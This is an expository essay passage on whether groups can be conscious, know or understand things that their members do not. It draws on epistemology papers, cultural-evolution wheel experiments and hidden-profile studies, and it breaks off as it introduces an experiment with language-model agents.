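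The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity involving the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished. The second burst was mostly missing, and the front of the brain carried little information about some features that people could plainly see. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture lasted. Some of the activity did last, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony. Some of each theory's predictions were correct, but others that its supporters had considered important failed.

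We cannot learn much about groups from these results, because the predictions concerned particular regions of the human brain, which a company does not have. Even if the results had fully supported the workspace theory, we would not know whether a workspace outside a brain is conscious. *The Philosophy of Science of Consciousness Science* describes a field in which many theories still compete to become the main paradigm. Mckilliam (2025), in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, suggests that our limited access to consciousness may make it hard to choose between them.

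Our confidence that a group is conscious should therefore depend mostly on our confidence in the theories. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.3 chance that every system with a global workspace has experiences, and a 0.5 chance that a certain company has such a workspace. If no other theory they take seriously implies that the company is conscious, the probability that it is conscious is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If they lower the first figure to 0.1 after reading the 2025 results, the probability falls to 0.05. Learning that the company has built a better aircraft might slightly raise the chance that it has a workspace, but it isn't evidence about whether systems with workspaces have experiences.

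### What evidence of group experience would look like

Evidence would have to begin with people, who can tell us what they experience. A theory would first need to predict better than its rivals when someone is conscious, in waking life, sleep and anaesthesia. Its supporters would then have to specify how it applies to groups, including what counts as a part and over what period to measure. Phi could be very different for a company observed every fifth of a second and the same company observed once a week.

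Researchers could then intervene in a group instead of only watching it. During an exercise on a ship, they might give one sailor a wrong bearing and trace how far the effects spread through the team, much as neuroscientists trace the effects of a magnetic pulse through the brain. It would be most useful to compare two teams that fix a ship's position equally well, where only one has the organisation that the theory requires. Differences in capability could not then explain any difference in what the theory implies about the two teams.

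This would show which team was conscious if the theory held for groups, but researchers would still need a reason to extend it from brains to teams. Cases halfway between one person and a group might provide one. If surgeons could link two people's brains and gradually add connections, the people could report whether their experiences had merged. A theory that had correctly predicted how many connections this took would have passed a test on more than a single brain. A company's statement that it is in pain would not provide similar evidence, because its employees would have written it.

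## Who knows and who understands in a group

We can find out what a company's employees know by asking them, though we can't learn what the company feels by reading its statements. The employees' answers usually differ, so "the company knows" could mean that one employee knows, that all of them do, or something else. In the 1980s the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses precisely defined several of these possibilities. They were studying networks of computers in which each machine has only part of the information, but their definitions work just as well for people.

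### Four ways for a group to know

Suppose a key is in a red, blue or green box. Ann knows it isn't in the red box, Ben knows it isn't in the blue one, and Carol has no idea which box it's in. The key is actually in the green box. On Halpern and Moses's approach, a person knows a statement if it is true in every situation the person can't rule out. Ann can't rule out the blue box or the green one, so she doesn't know where the key is, and neither do the others.

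For a group and a statement p, there are four states, from the weakest to the strongest:

- *Distributed knowledge* (D p): p is true in every situation that no member can rule out.
- *Someone knows* (S p): at least one member knows that p.
- *Everyone knows* (E p): each member knows that p.
- *Common knowledge* (C p): everyone knows that p, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In symbols, E p, and E E p, and E E E p, and so on.

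Each state implies the weaker ones, but not the reverse. Ann, Ben and Carol start with distributed knowledge that the key is in the green box, because green is the only colour that none of them can rule out, but nobody knows it individually. If Ann now looks in the green box while the others are away, someone knows, but not everyone. She then phones Ben and Carol separately to tell them, without mentioning the other call. Now everyone knows where the key is, but Ben doesn't know whether Carol knows, so it isn't common knowledge. It would have been if Ann had told them both in the same room.

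Common knowledge can be hard to get. If Ann emails Ben some news and emails sometimes go missing, she doesn't know that he knows it until he replies. He doesn't know that she has his reply until she confirms it, and so on. Each message adds one more level of knowledge about knowledge, and Halpern and Moses proved that no number of such messages produces common knowledge.

Distributed knowledge, by contrast, requires very little. Three strangers on different continents could have distributed knowledge of where the key is and never find it. The three could also find the key without being in any of the four states beforehand, by opening every box. So we can't infer what a group's members knew at the start from their finding the key.

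### The muddy children

A well-known puzzle shows what a public announcement adds to what everyone already knows. Three children, Dora, Emil and Finn, have been playing outside, and Dora and Emil have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them knows that they are muddy, and each time the children answer truthfully and at the same moment.

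The father's statement tells the children something new, even though each of them can already see at least one muddy forehead and so knows that someone is muddy. Before he speaks, Dora doesn't know that Emil knows this. For all she knows, she is clean, in which case Emil would see two clean foreheads and wouldn't know that there was any mud.

After the announcement, the children can rule out possibilities together:

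| Stage | Who might be muddy, going only by what all three have heard |
|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | Any of the 8 combinations, including nobody |
| After he speaks | The 7 combinations with at least one muddy child |
| After nobody says yes to his first question | The 4 combinations with at least two muddy children |
| After Dora and Emil say yes to his second question | Only Dora and Emil |

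If only one child were muddy, that child would see no mud on the others, remember the announcement and say yes the first time. Nobody does, so at least two are muddy. Dora can see that Finn is clean, so she must be the second muddy child. Emil reasons the same way. In general, if k children are muddy, they all say yes the kth time they are asked.

Without the announcement, the father could keep asking forever. A child who saw no mud would have no reason to say yes, so nobody could learn anything from the silence. Whispering the announcement to each child separately wouldn't help, because each already knew it. The announcement works because all the children hear it and know that the others have heard it.

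In this puzzle, success is good evidence of what individuals know. If the children reliably get the answer on the right round, they are probably reasoning about one another's knowledge, since it is hard to think of another way to do it. But the puzzle also assumes that the children reason perfectly and believe the others do too, which isn't true of real children or most adults.

### Can a group know what no member knows?

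Ann, Ben and Carol had distributed knowledge before any of them knew where the key was. Some philosophers think that a group in such a position can literally know something that no member even believes. Koscholke (2020), in *Justified Group Belief, Group Knowledge and Being in a Position to Know*, argues for this with the example of Mrs Smith, who founded a lemonade company and wants to protect its secret recipe. She chooses a password with one character for each employee. If there are four employees and the password is LIME, she tells them the following, all of it true:

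- Employee 1: the first letter is L.
- Employee 2: if the first letter is L, the second is I.
- Employee 3: if the second letter is I, the third is M.
- Employee 4: if the third letter is M, the fourth is E.

The employees can deduce that the last letter is E only if all four work together. Koscholke claims that the group therefore knows the password, though no member does.

One might object that employee 4 would guess E because Mrs Smith mentioned it. Koscholke answers a similar worry by pointing out that the inference would be a fallacy, but it would still be a good guess. Mrs Smith could avoid the problem by giving each employee a random digit and using the last digit of the sum as the code. Three employees together would then have only a one-in-ten chance of guessing it.

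Jennifer Lackey, whose theory of group belief is Koscholke's target, would say that the employees are only in a position to know the password. She compares such cases to an unopened letter in which a friend confesses to a crime. If the letter is on my desk, I could easily find out what my friend did, but I don't know until I read it.

Koscholke replies that people know many things they have never accessed. Someone who knows that it is Thursday also knows that it is either Thursday or raining in Lima, even if she has never thought about Lima's weather. This reply relies on the idealisation, also built into Halpern and Moses's definitions, that people know everything that follows from what they know. By that standard, anyone who knew the axioms of geometry would know every theorem. The Thursday example is plausible because the step is so small that she would take it as soon as anyone asked,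 but the employees would have to find one another, agree to cooperate and compare notes.

Koscholke also borrows an example from Alexander Bird, who says that in 1945 the Americans, British and Canadians knew how to build an atomic bomb, although the knowledge was secret and far from accessible. This doesn't help much with the password example, because the people who built the bomb had access to the knowledge even though most citizens didn't.

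In another argument, a closed room contains either one person who knows the password or the whole group of employees. Someone outside passes in written questions and gets much the same answers in both cases, so if the single person knows the password, the group should too. But the employees have to combine their pieces before they can answer, and by then at least one of them probably knows the password. The answers show that the group can work out the password, but not that it knew the password before the question arrived. The same objection applies to Koscholke's argument that the group must know the password because it can properly act on it to reveal the recipe. The group can do so only after the employees have worked out the password.

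Koscholke's best argument is about ordinary language. It would be natural for Mrs Smith to say that she wanted the whole group, but no smaller part of it, to know the password. But she could just as naturally say that she wanted only the whole group to be able to work it out. Koscholke doesn't consider any of the arguments conclusive. Everyone in this dispute agrees that no individual employee knows the password, so even if the group knows it, we can't infer anything from that about what its members know.

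### A paper with 99 authors

In real research, unlike in the password case, somebody usually draws the conclusion, but often nobody has checked everything it depends on. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team divided into five regional groups, looked at more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 charm events.

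Nobody could have done all of this alone, and many of the authors wouldn't know how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. A few people wrote a draft, which the others corrected and argued about. All 99 were experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that their results might require. They also couldn't have designed and built all the equipment.

Hardwig reduces this kind of dependence to a chain of five people:

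- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows that m, and that if m, then o.
- D knows that B knows that n, that C knows that o, and that if n and o, then p.
- E knows that D knows that p.

D has concluded that p without checking m, n or o, and E has only D's word for it. Hardwig thinks we have to count p as known, because otherwise most of science wouldn't be knowledge. He says we could hold that D and E know p by trusting others, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. Or we could hold instead that the community of five knows p, and that D can say only "we know", not "I know".

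Hardwig suggests that the second option may be easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand what it knows and have the evidence for it. But it isn't obvious that the community meets this condition. Somebody has each piece of evidence, but it doesn't follow that anyone, or the community, understands how the pieces support p. The option of knowing by trust at least makes it clear that someone can know p without understanding it.

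Trust can be well or badly founded. Suppose that A's claim, B's claim, C's inference and D's inference each have an independent 0.95 chance of being right. The chance that all four are right is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. D therefore needs good reasons to think the others are reliable, which is different from having evidence for m and n. Learning that A is a careful physicist gives D a reason to believe m, but on Hardwig's view it doesn't add to A's evidence for m.

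Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, avoids Hardwig's choice by distinguishing between producing knowledge and possessing it. On this view, a collaboration produces knowledge that no scientist could have produced alone, but individual scientists can then possess it as experts, without just taking others' word for it. Giere also saw no need for a knower above the individual scientists, while Karin Knorr-Cetina, who studied experiments at CERN, held that the experiment itself was the knower. Uygun Tunç objects that if only the collaboration can know its results, then nobody, strictly speaking, learns anything from our most successful research.

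An imaginary example from Bird makes the dispute especially clear. One member of a two-person research team establishes p, and the other establishes that if p, then q. They never talk to each other, and an assistant publishes q by prior arrangement. Bird thinks that the team knows q although neither researcher does. Uygun Tunç points out that nothing in the example would change if both researchers were dead. This is a good objection to Bird's example, but it has less force in the case of 99 physicists who met to argue about their draft.

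### Knowing a result and understanding it

Hardwig imagines an eminent physicist telling him that a quark is a fundamental particle. He can check the physicist's credentials and repeat the sentence, and perhaps he knows that it is true, but he has no idea what a quark is, let alone any understanding of why it is a fundamental particle.

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2021) gives three minimal conditions for understanding why something is so. A person must represent it along with the reasons for it, get it right, and grasp how the reasons support it. A student who recites a memorised proof can meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. The student has all the reasons in the right order, but may be unable to say which step would fail if an assumption changed.

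Boyd then compares two accounts of what it would be for a group to understand something:

- The *deflationary* account: a group understands something if and only if all or most of its members do.
- The *inflationary* account: whether a group understands something does not depend solely on whether its members do.

Boyd's main counterexample to the deflationary account is a pair of historians, Celine and Tamika, who disagree about why Rome fell. Celine blames barbarian invasions and Tamika blames corruption. In the example both causes were real, and either would have been enough. Each historian therefore understands the fall of Rome to some degree, and can explain it and draw lessons from it. But the pair can't agree on an explanation, and anyone who consulted them together would probably come away confused. Boyd concludes that the group doesn't understand why Rome fell, even though both its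 members do.

A defender of the deflationary account could reply that Celine and Tamika understand different things, since Celine understands how invasions brought Rome down and Tamika understands how corruption did. If a group understands something only when most of its members share an explanation of it, then the account agrees with Boyd that the pair doesn't understand Rome's fall as a group.

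Members whose explanations partly overlap are a less clear case. Boyd's example uses letters, but it also works with three engineers who know that a bridge collapsed. The bridge was both corroded and overloaded.

| | Was it corroded? | Was it overloaded? | Did corrosion contribute? | Did overloading contribute? | Was it both together? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
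| Engineer B | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Engineer C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

This is the discursive dilemma again. The group lacks the full explanation if we count the members who accept all of it, but has it if we combine the majority's view on each part. Boyd doesn't think the problem is insurmountable for the deflationary account.

### Two repair shops

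The inflationary account avoids these problems but has to explain how a group could grasp something that none of its members grasps. Boyd starts with a physical analogy in which four friends pull a man out of a fast river with a rope that none of them could have held alone. The group grasps the rope because its members rely on one another. He suggests that a group likewise grasps an explanation if it represents the relevant facts and reasons, and its members rely on one another to reach a shared goal. They must recognise that they are contributing to that goal and that they couldn't reach it alone. In a very large laboratory, people need only rely directly on their own team, as long as the teams rely on one another.

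The reliance has to be mutual. If one of the friends is a bodybuilder who does all the pulling while the others pretend to help, only he has a grip on the rope. The same is true of a school project when one student does all the work.

Boyd's main example compares two car repair shops with equally skilled specialists. At Dependable Autobody, the specialists trust one another and pass each car along in an orderly way. At Dysfunctional Autobody, they don't get along, they work haphazardly, and they keep checking one another's work. Both shops usually fix the cars, though Dysfunctional takes longer. Suppose a car makes an odd noise because of a combined problem with its brakes and wheel alignment. Boyd says that Dependable could understand the noise, since its mechanics would discover the cause by talking to one another and could explain it to the owner. Dysfunctional might get rid of the noise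 without being able to say what caused it.

The example shows that two groups can have the same basic capability but differ in what they understand. Mutual reliance may not explain the difference, because the shops also differ in how much their mechanics communicate. Mechanics who trusted one another completely but never talked would meet Boyd's condition and could still miss a problem that involved both brakes and alignment. Double-checking is also sometimes useful. The crew of the *Palau* caught most of their errors that way.

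Boyd considers the objection that Dependable only produces understanding, which some individual then possesses. He replies that no mechanic understands how to fix a whole car, so if the understanding belongs to anything, it must belong to the group. He adds that only the group can deal with every kind of fault, and that we would consult the shop, not any one mechanic, as an expert.

These replies aren't decisive. The understanding might exist only in pieces, with neither the shop nor any one mechanic having all of it. If the shop can tell the owner how the brakes and the alignment together caused the noise, somebody there has presumably made the connection and understands the noise. Two mechanics might each explain half of it, but then the owner would have to put the halves together. Boyd's case for group understanding is stronger when it concerns how to fix cars in general, which may be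 too much for any one mechanic to understand.

### Judging a group by its abilities

Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, defines understanding a topic as having enough of the abilities appropriate to it. Memorising a few answers isn't enough, because someone who has only done that will soon fail at related tasks, such as explaining the topic in different words, recovering from a mistake or saying what would have happened if things had been different. Delarivière sees no need for a special mental state behind these abilities, because we couldn't observe it in other people and wouldn't value it if it didn't enable them to do anything.

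This leaves the question of whether the abilities belong to the group or to its members. Delarivière's answer adapts an idea from Daniel Dennett. We should treat something as an agent if we can explain and predict its behaviour well by attributing beliefs, aims and methods to it. Imagine three groups that each take the same exam, one too well designed for anybody to pass it by memorising:

| Group | How it answers | Who understands the topic |
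|---|---|---|
| Composite Class | Experts and non-experts each add their own answers to one paper | Some of the members |
| Summative Class | The class writes down what all or most members agree on | The members, with "the class" as shorthand |
| Expert Planet | Every inhabitant does the job of one neuron in an expert's brain | The planet |

The Expert Planet is a larger version of Block's nation, used here to ask whether it understands the exam rather than whether it has experiences. If understanding only requires having the right abilities, the planet understands the exam, even if its inhabitants know nothing about the topic.

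Talk about the planet is harder to translate into talk about its members than talk about the Summative Class is. Delarivière gives the example of a group that answers by averaging. If one member thinks that 3 + 2 is 4 and another thinks it is 6, the group answers 5, which neither of them believes. But the members' beliefs explain that answer so easily that there is no point in treating the group as a separate thinker. There is no such simple explanation for the planet.

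On Delarivière's account, whether a group understands something depends partly on how simple an explanation we can find. If somebody discovered a simple way to explain the planet's answers by its inhabitants' beliefs, the planet would no longer count as the one that understands, even though it had not changed. Delarivière can accept this, since the account treats an agent as whatever it is useful to describe as one. But many people who ask whether a group understands something want to know about the group itself, not which description of it is most useful.

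On this account, a wide enough range of capabilities shows that a person or group understands. One narrow capability, such as repeating a memorised answer, isn't enough, and even the widest range doesn't show that every participant in a group understands. Delarivière leaves open whether any actual group qualifies.

### Teachers who don't believe what they teach

In *Understanding phenomena*, Malfatti (2022) argues that a group can understand something that none of its members understands. Malfatti supports this by adding a condition about commitment. To understand a phenomenon, someone must reasonably endorse an adequate and intelligible "epistemic mediator" that accounts for it, such as a theory, model or map. A mediator is adequate if a suitably prepared person can get accurate information from it, and intelligible if the person trying to understand knows how to use it. Endorsing a mediator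 means taking it to be a good guide to reality, whereas we can accept almost anything temporarily for practical purposes, as when someone explains astrology to entertain dinner guests.

Malfatti first imagines a panel of experts who disagree about COVID-19 and have to recommend a treatment. Each prefers a different theory, so they settle on the one that everybody ranks second, and it turns out to be right. The panel seems to endorse a theory that none of its members endorses. Malfatti recognizes that the example is weak because the panel was lucky. With a different voting procedure, it could easily have chosen a worse theory.

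The main example is a group of science teachers who all privately deny that people are changing the climate. They form a research group for a school event about the environment, read the scientific reports and answer pupils' questions. They agree that as a group they should follow the scientific consensus. Each teacher can explain the theory of human-caused climate change, draw conclusions from it and tell a pupil why cycling to school helps. According to Malfatti, the group endorses the theory and so understands climate change, but no individual teacher understands it, because none of them endorses the theory.

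One could doubt that the group endorses anything. It has no conflicting beliefs about the climate only because its members have agreed to set theirs aside, so they may just be playing a part together. More importantly, the teachers can explain as much as the group can. Malfatti concedes in a note that every teacher understands the theory itself, and suggests that the example could be changed so that only the group understands it. As it stands, the example shows that a group can be committed to a theory its members reject, but not that it can understand a theory they don't.

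### "The community understands" as loose talk

Khalifa and Goldberg, in *Do Scientific Communities Understand?*, think that we can do without group understanding, at least for whole scientific communities. They discuss sentences such as "the neuroscientific community understands how hunger affects aggression" and propose that we treat them as loose talk. Such a sentence is appropriate if at least one member of the community meets two conditions:

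- The member understands the phenomenon partly because of social factors associated with the community.
- Someone has communicated this understanding in accordance with the community's norms, usually by publishing it.

Khalifa and Goldberg support this with a review article about aggression in animals. One paragraph on hunger draws on twelve publications by 67 co-authors. A neuroscientist who writes or studies such a review depends on other people's experiments, instruments and standards of evidence. But the neuroscientist still understands how hunger affects aggression, and we don't need a further subject to explain how the neuroscientist came to understand it.

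Khalifa and Goldberg reject the idea that information alone is enough for a group to know something. If a thermometer posts a fluid's temperature on a website that nobody in the laboratory visits, the team doesn't know the temperature but is in a position to know it. Lackey would say the same about the employees and their password. Khalifa and Goldberg also argue that when machine-learning algorithms discover causes and publish their results automatically, nobody understands the results until a person takes them up.

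One difficulty for the proposal is that some phenomena may be too complicated for anyone to understand fully. We then couldn't say that the community understands them fully, though we could say that it understands them to some extent if at least one member does. A collectivist might object that this fails to recognise what the community has achieved. Khalifa and Goldberg could reply that in such cases we find many people with partial understanding, and that calling this the community's full understanding adds nothing. They claim only that their account does at least as well as accounts with collective subjects, and they don't extend it to laboratories or groups of co-authors. It therefore doesn't refute what Boyd says about repair shops.

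Khalifa and Goldberg's account also allows a community to "understand" something that nearly all its members reject. They accept that the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543, because Copernicus did and had published his theory, although most astronomers disagreed with him. Many readers will find that strange. If Khalifa and Goldberg are right about how we should use sentences that say a group understands something, one member's understanding can be enough to make them true.

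### Testing whether every participant understands

"The group understands" can mean that at least one member understands, such as a single astronomer, or that the members can do together what none of them can do alone, as a team of mechanics might. "Every participant understands" is true only if each of them does. To test this, we need to question the participants separately, before they can confer, because otherwise one knowledgeable person could answer for everybody.

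We also have to decide what they are supposed to understand. A brake specialist may understand brakes perfectly without understanding why this particular car makes a noise. Boyd cites a list of abilities by the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes explaining something in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Together with Delarivière's emphasis on recovering from mistakes, it suggests four kinds of question for the mechanics:

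| Test | Question for each mechanic alone |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Why does the car make this noise? |
| Prediction under change | What would happen to the noise if we corrected the alignment but left the brakes as they are? |
| Error detection | This report blames the brakes alone. Is anything wrong with it? |
| Transfer | A van with different brakes makes a similar noise. What would you check, and why? |

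Explanations are the easiest to rehearse, so it helps to ask follow-up questions. An error-detection test should include some correct reports, or a mechanic could pass by objecting to everything. Transfer is the hardest to fake, but a mechanic might also fail because he knows nothing about vans, so the new case should need the same explanation and little new knowledge.

A strict test can easily give the wrong result for a whole group. Suppose ten mechanics each answer four questions, one of each kind. Someone who understands the noise has a 0.95 chance of getting any one question right, and someone who doesn't has a 0.5 chance. If we require all four answers to be correct, a mechanic who doesn't understand has only about a 6% chance of passing. But even if all ten understand, the chance that they all pass is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

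Asking each mechanic ten questions and requiring eight correct answers would be better. If the answers are independent, the chance of passing without understanding is then about 5%, while the chance that ten mechanics who all understand will all pass rises to about 89%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why one wrong answer isn't good evidence that someone in the group doesn't understand.

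Asking the whole group the same questions is also useful. If the mechanics answer well together but several of them fail alone, their joint success doesn't depend on everyone's understanding. Celine and Tamika would show the opposite pattern, since each could give a coherent explanation of the fall of Rome alone, but they couldn't agree on one together.

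## Experiments on groups that succeed without shared understanding

Several experiments have measured both how well groups do at a task and whether their members understand it. People often do well at a task that few of them understand, so a group's success doesn't show that every member understands what they are doing. The surest way to find that out is to question them one by one, though this takes time.

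### A wheel that gets faster

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the best-known of these experiments in 2019. They wanted to know how people came to make things as good as bows and kayaks. One answer is that people are clever enough to work out what makes a bow shoot well. Another is that each generation copies the better bows it has seen, including small changes that happened to help, without needing to know why they helped.

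The experiment used a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke. Each weight could slide to any of 12 positions, which gives 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel rolled down a sloping track one metre long, and two properties determined how long this took:

- The *moment of inertia* depends on how far the weights are from the axle. A wheel with its weights close to the axle is easier to get spinning.
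- The *centre of mass* affects the start. A wheel accelerates better at first if its centre of mass is above the axle and towards the downhill side.

The best wheel is a compromise, because the centre of mass can move away from the axle only if some of the weights do.

The participants were university students in Lille, arranged in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Everyone except the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and the speed each produced. The students' pay depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to pass on good wheels.

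The first people in the chains finished with wheels that averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for the metre. The fifth people reached 145.7 metres per hour, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed a little over 70% of the gap between the first people's average and the maximum.

After their five attempts, the students looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which one in each pair would be faster. Five pairs differed in inertia and five in centre of mass. The first people in the chains averaged 4.60 correct answers and the fifth people averaged 4.47. The wheels improved a lot along the chains, but the fifth people understood them no better than the first.

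A chain of people can improve its results just by keeping the best one so far, even if every attempt is random. Suppose each attempt is a random draw between 0 and 1. The best of five draws averages 5/6, or about 0.83, and the best of 25 averages 25/26, or about 0.96. People in such a chain need to know only which result was higher. The students didn't choose at random, since from the start they favoured wheels with the centre of mass in the middle or towards the top on the downhill side. But they could see which wheels were fast, so they could keep the good ones.

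In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory of the wheel for the next person. Speed rose at about the same rate as before, and understanding barely changed, although the last people in these chains did slightly better on the test.

The theories themselves help explain why. Of the 56 students who inherited one, 15 received a theory about inertia, 17 one about the centre of mass, and only 6 one that covered both. The other 18 received theories that covered neither. Students who had read about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They then did better on the inertia questions than students without a theory, but worse on the centre-of-mass questions. Theories about the centre of mass had the opposite effect.

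The students with a theory probably had a lopsided understanding because they built only balanced wheels and never saw what an unbalanced one does. Students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same lopsided understanding. A partly correct explanation can therefore leave people knowing less about the rest of the problem, because they stop looking at it.

### Did the test miss what people understood?

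François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon suspected the test was at fault. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, an account by a member of the Lyon team, explains that the Lille students could also answer "no difference", which was always wrong. Students who assumed the three answers would be correct equally often might have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time.

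The Lille scores are hard to interpret. Someone who picked among the three answers at random would average 3.3 out of 10. Someone who realised that the wheels always differed, and guessed between the other two answers, would average 5, which is more than the students scored.

The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They wrote two new 24-question tests without the "no difference" option, and also gave them to a control group that had never used the wheel. This time, understanding increased along the chains together with speed.

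This is good evidence against the claim that understanding stays the same while technology improves, but it doesn't show that understanding caused the improvement. People later in a chain inherited better wheels, and working with a good wheel may have taught them something about why it was good. Another paper on the Lyon side of the dispute, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, proposes how understanding could cause improvement. People may reconstruct a good solution by reasoning, even from an imperfect version, instead of copying blindly.

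A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, repeated the experiment with 90 participants in Gothenburg (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They ran three kinds of chain, all of which passed on written theories. One followed the Lille procedure. In another, the experimenter asked participants to explain their reasoning as they worked. In the third, participants passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. The wheels got faster in all three, and the changes in procedure made little difference.

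Högberg and colleagues also dropped the "no difference" answer. Test scores rose slightly along the chains, but a participant's score was unrelated to the speed of their wheels. The researchers therefore also graded the written theories from 0 to 4 for how much they got right about inertia and the centre of mass. The theories improved over the first four generations, and people with faster wheels tended to write better ones. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong thing, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of wheels.

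They also doubt that the wheel was as unfamiliar as the Lille team had intended. Participants used general ideas about momentum and weight that they already had. One wrote that the wheel was faster when it gained momentum early and most of the weight producing that momentum was on one spoke, which is a reasonable start towards understanding the effect of the centre of mass.

The better theories are weaker evidence of understanding than they seem, though. Participants could read the previous person's theory before writing their own, so they could keep its good parts and add a little. Theories might then improve along a chain, much as the wheels did, without each writer understanding much more than the last. Good theories would also tend to accompany good wheels simply because both improved over the generations. Even if the comparison test doesn't measure understanding, it is odd that people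 who could explain the wheel well were no better at saying which of two wheels would win.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* reports Olivier Morin's objection that imperfect understanding is still understanding and that the students did not tinker at random. It adds that the Lille team accept that intelligence plays some role. They deny, however, that a technology can improve only as fast as its users' understanding of it.

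### Taking the understanding out of the task

Speed and test scores could each affect the other, so comparing them can't settle what understanding contributes. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex therefore varied how much there was to understand. They ran two experiments, each with 450 people in chains of five, and paid participants up to 40 pence per attempt.

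Some participants adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four sliders without knowing that a wheel was involved, but each setting paid the same as it would have on the wheel. A third set had the same sliders, but with the payments shuffled at random among the settings. Each setting still paid the same amount every time, but that amount was unrelated to the payments for similar settings.

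| Version of the task | Average gain per generation, first experiment | Average gain per generation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | 1.23 pence | 0.74 pence |
| Sliders with the wheel's payments | 1.61 pence | 1.01 pence |
| Sliders with shuffled payments | 1.29 pence | 0.97 pence |

The chains with shuffled payments also improved. Nobody in them could have understood why one setting was better than another, because there was no reason for the difference. This is the clearest evidence in the dispute that a chain can improve without understanding.

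People still did better when the payments followed a pattern. In the first experiment, those whose sliders had the wheel's payments earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with shuffled payments. Some of this was luck, because many people began by setting all four sliders at equal distances, and a balanced wheel always rolls. Balanced settings paid 22.6 pence on average, and unbalanced ones paid 8.4 pence.

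In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed this advantage by making one weight twice as heavy and asking for the slowest wheel that would still roll. The benefit of having a pattern fell to about 4 pence, and most of it came in the first three generations. After that, the best remaining settings were close to ones that didn't roll, and a rough idea of how the wheel worked was no longer precise enough to help. Seeing an actual wheel gave people no advantage over the sliders in either experiment.

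Derex worked on both this study and the Lille one, so it isn't independent support. It also tests only how people improve something that already exists. Saral and colleagues acknowledge that inventing a new technology may require more reasoning than adjusting an old one.

Copying may also be easier for people than inference. Nakawake and Kobayashi (2022), in *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, had people design virtual arrowheads. Some could see designs better than their own, some could see only worse ones, and some worked alone. In the second of three rounds, those who saw better designs averaged 822 points out of about 1,000, compared with 626 for people working alone. Seeing worse designs hardly helped, with an average of 638. Simple computer programs could benefit from seeing failures in the same task, so the failures did contain useful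 information. But people have to infer what to change from a failure, whereas they can copy a success without knowing why it worked.

*Cultural evolution* (2021) discusses a field study of what hunters among the Hadza, a foraging people, know about how their bows work. The results suggest that sophisticated technology can develop without complete causal understanding.

Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, conclude from earlier experiments that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for a technology to keep improving. They accept that chains are artificial because people outside the laboratory usually learn from several others and more than once. Selection is probably more powerful there, because a good design is less likely to disappear when one person fails to pass it on.

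### When the facts never come together

A chain of participants can keep the better wheel because everyone sees how fast it goes. A committee choosing whom to hire gets no such feedback before it decides, so it has to rely on what its members know. Psychologists study such decisions with *hidden profiles*, in which the best option becomes apparent only when members combine facts they hold separately. Garold Stasser and William Titus started this research in 1985 with groups of students who chose between imaginary candidates for student president.

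Suppose three people are choosing between Adams and Brown. Adams has six strengths and Brown has four, all equally important. All three know Brown's four strengths, but each knows only two of Adams's, and no two people know the same one. Everyone therefore prefers Brown by four to two, although Adams is better by six to four.

Talking may not correct the mistake. Suppose each person has a 0.4 chance of mentioning any strength they know about. One of Adams's strengths comes up only if the one person who knows it mentions it, so its chance is 0.4. One of Brown's comes up unless all three stay silent about it:

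1 − 0.6³ = 0.784

On average, the group will hear 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 of Adams's strengths and 4 × 0.784 ≈ 3.1 of Brown's, because facts that more people know have more chances to come up. Brown still looks better at the end of the discussion, even though nobody has been stubborn or dishonest.

Experiments with real groups show the same tendency. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) cites Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups discussed substantially more shared information than information only one member had. They were also far less likely to solve hidden profiles than groups whose members all had complete information.

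The committee's members together know enough to conclude that Adams is better, so the committee has distributed knowledge of this, but it still fails. If it had succeeded, we could reasonably infer that somebody had put the facts together, but not that everyone had. One member, acting as secretary, could collect a written list from each person, count the strengths and announce that Adams had won, while the other two still thought Brown was the stronger candidate.

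### Better rules or better reasoners

Han, an engineer at New York University, tested this kind of problem with groups of artificial agents based on language models. He wanted to distinguish between improving a group by giving it a more capable reasoner and improving it by changing the rules for how information reaches the decision-maker. Han calls such rules an institution.

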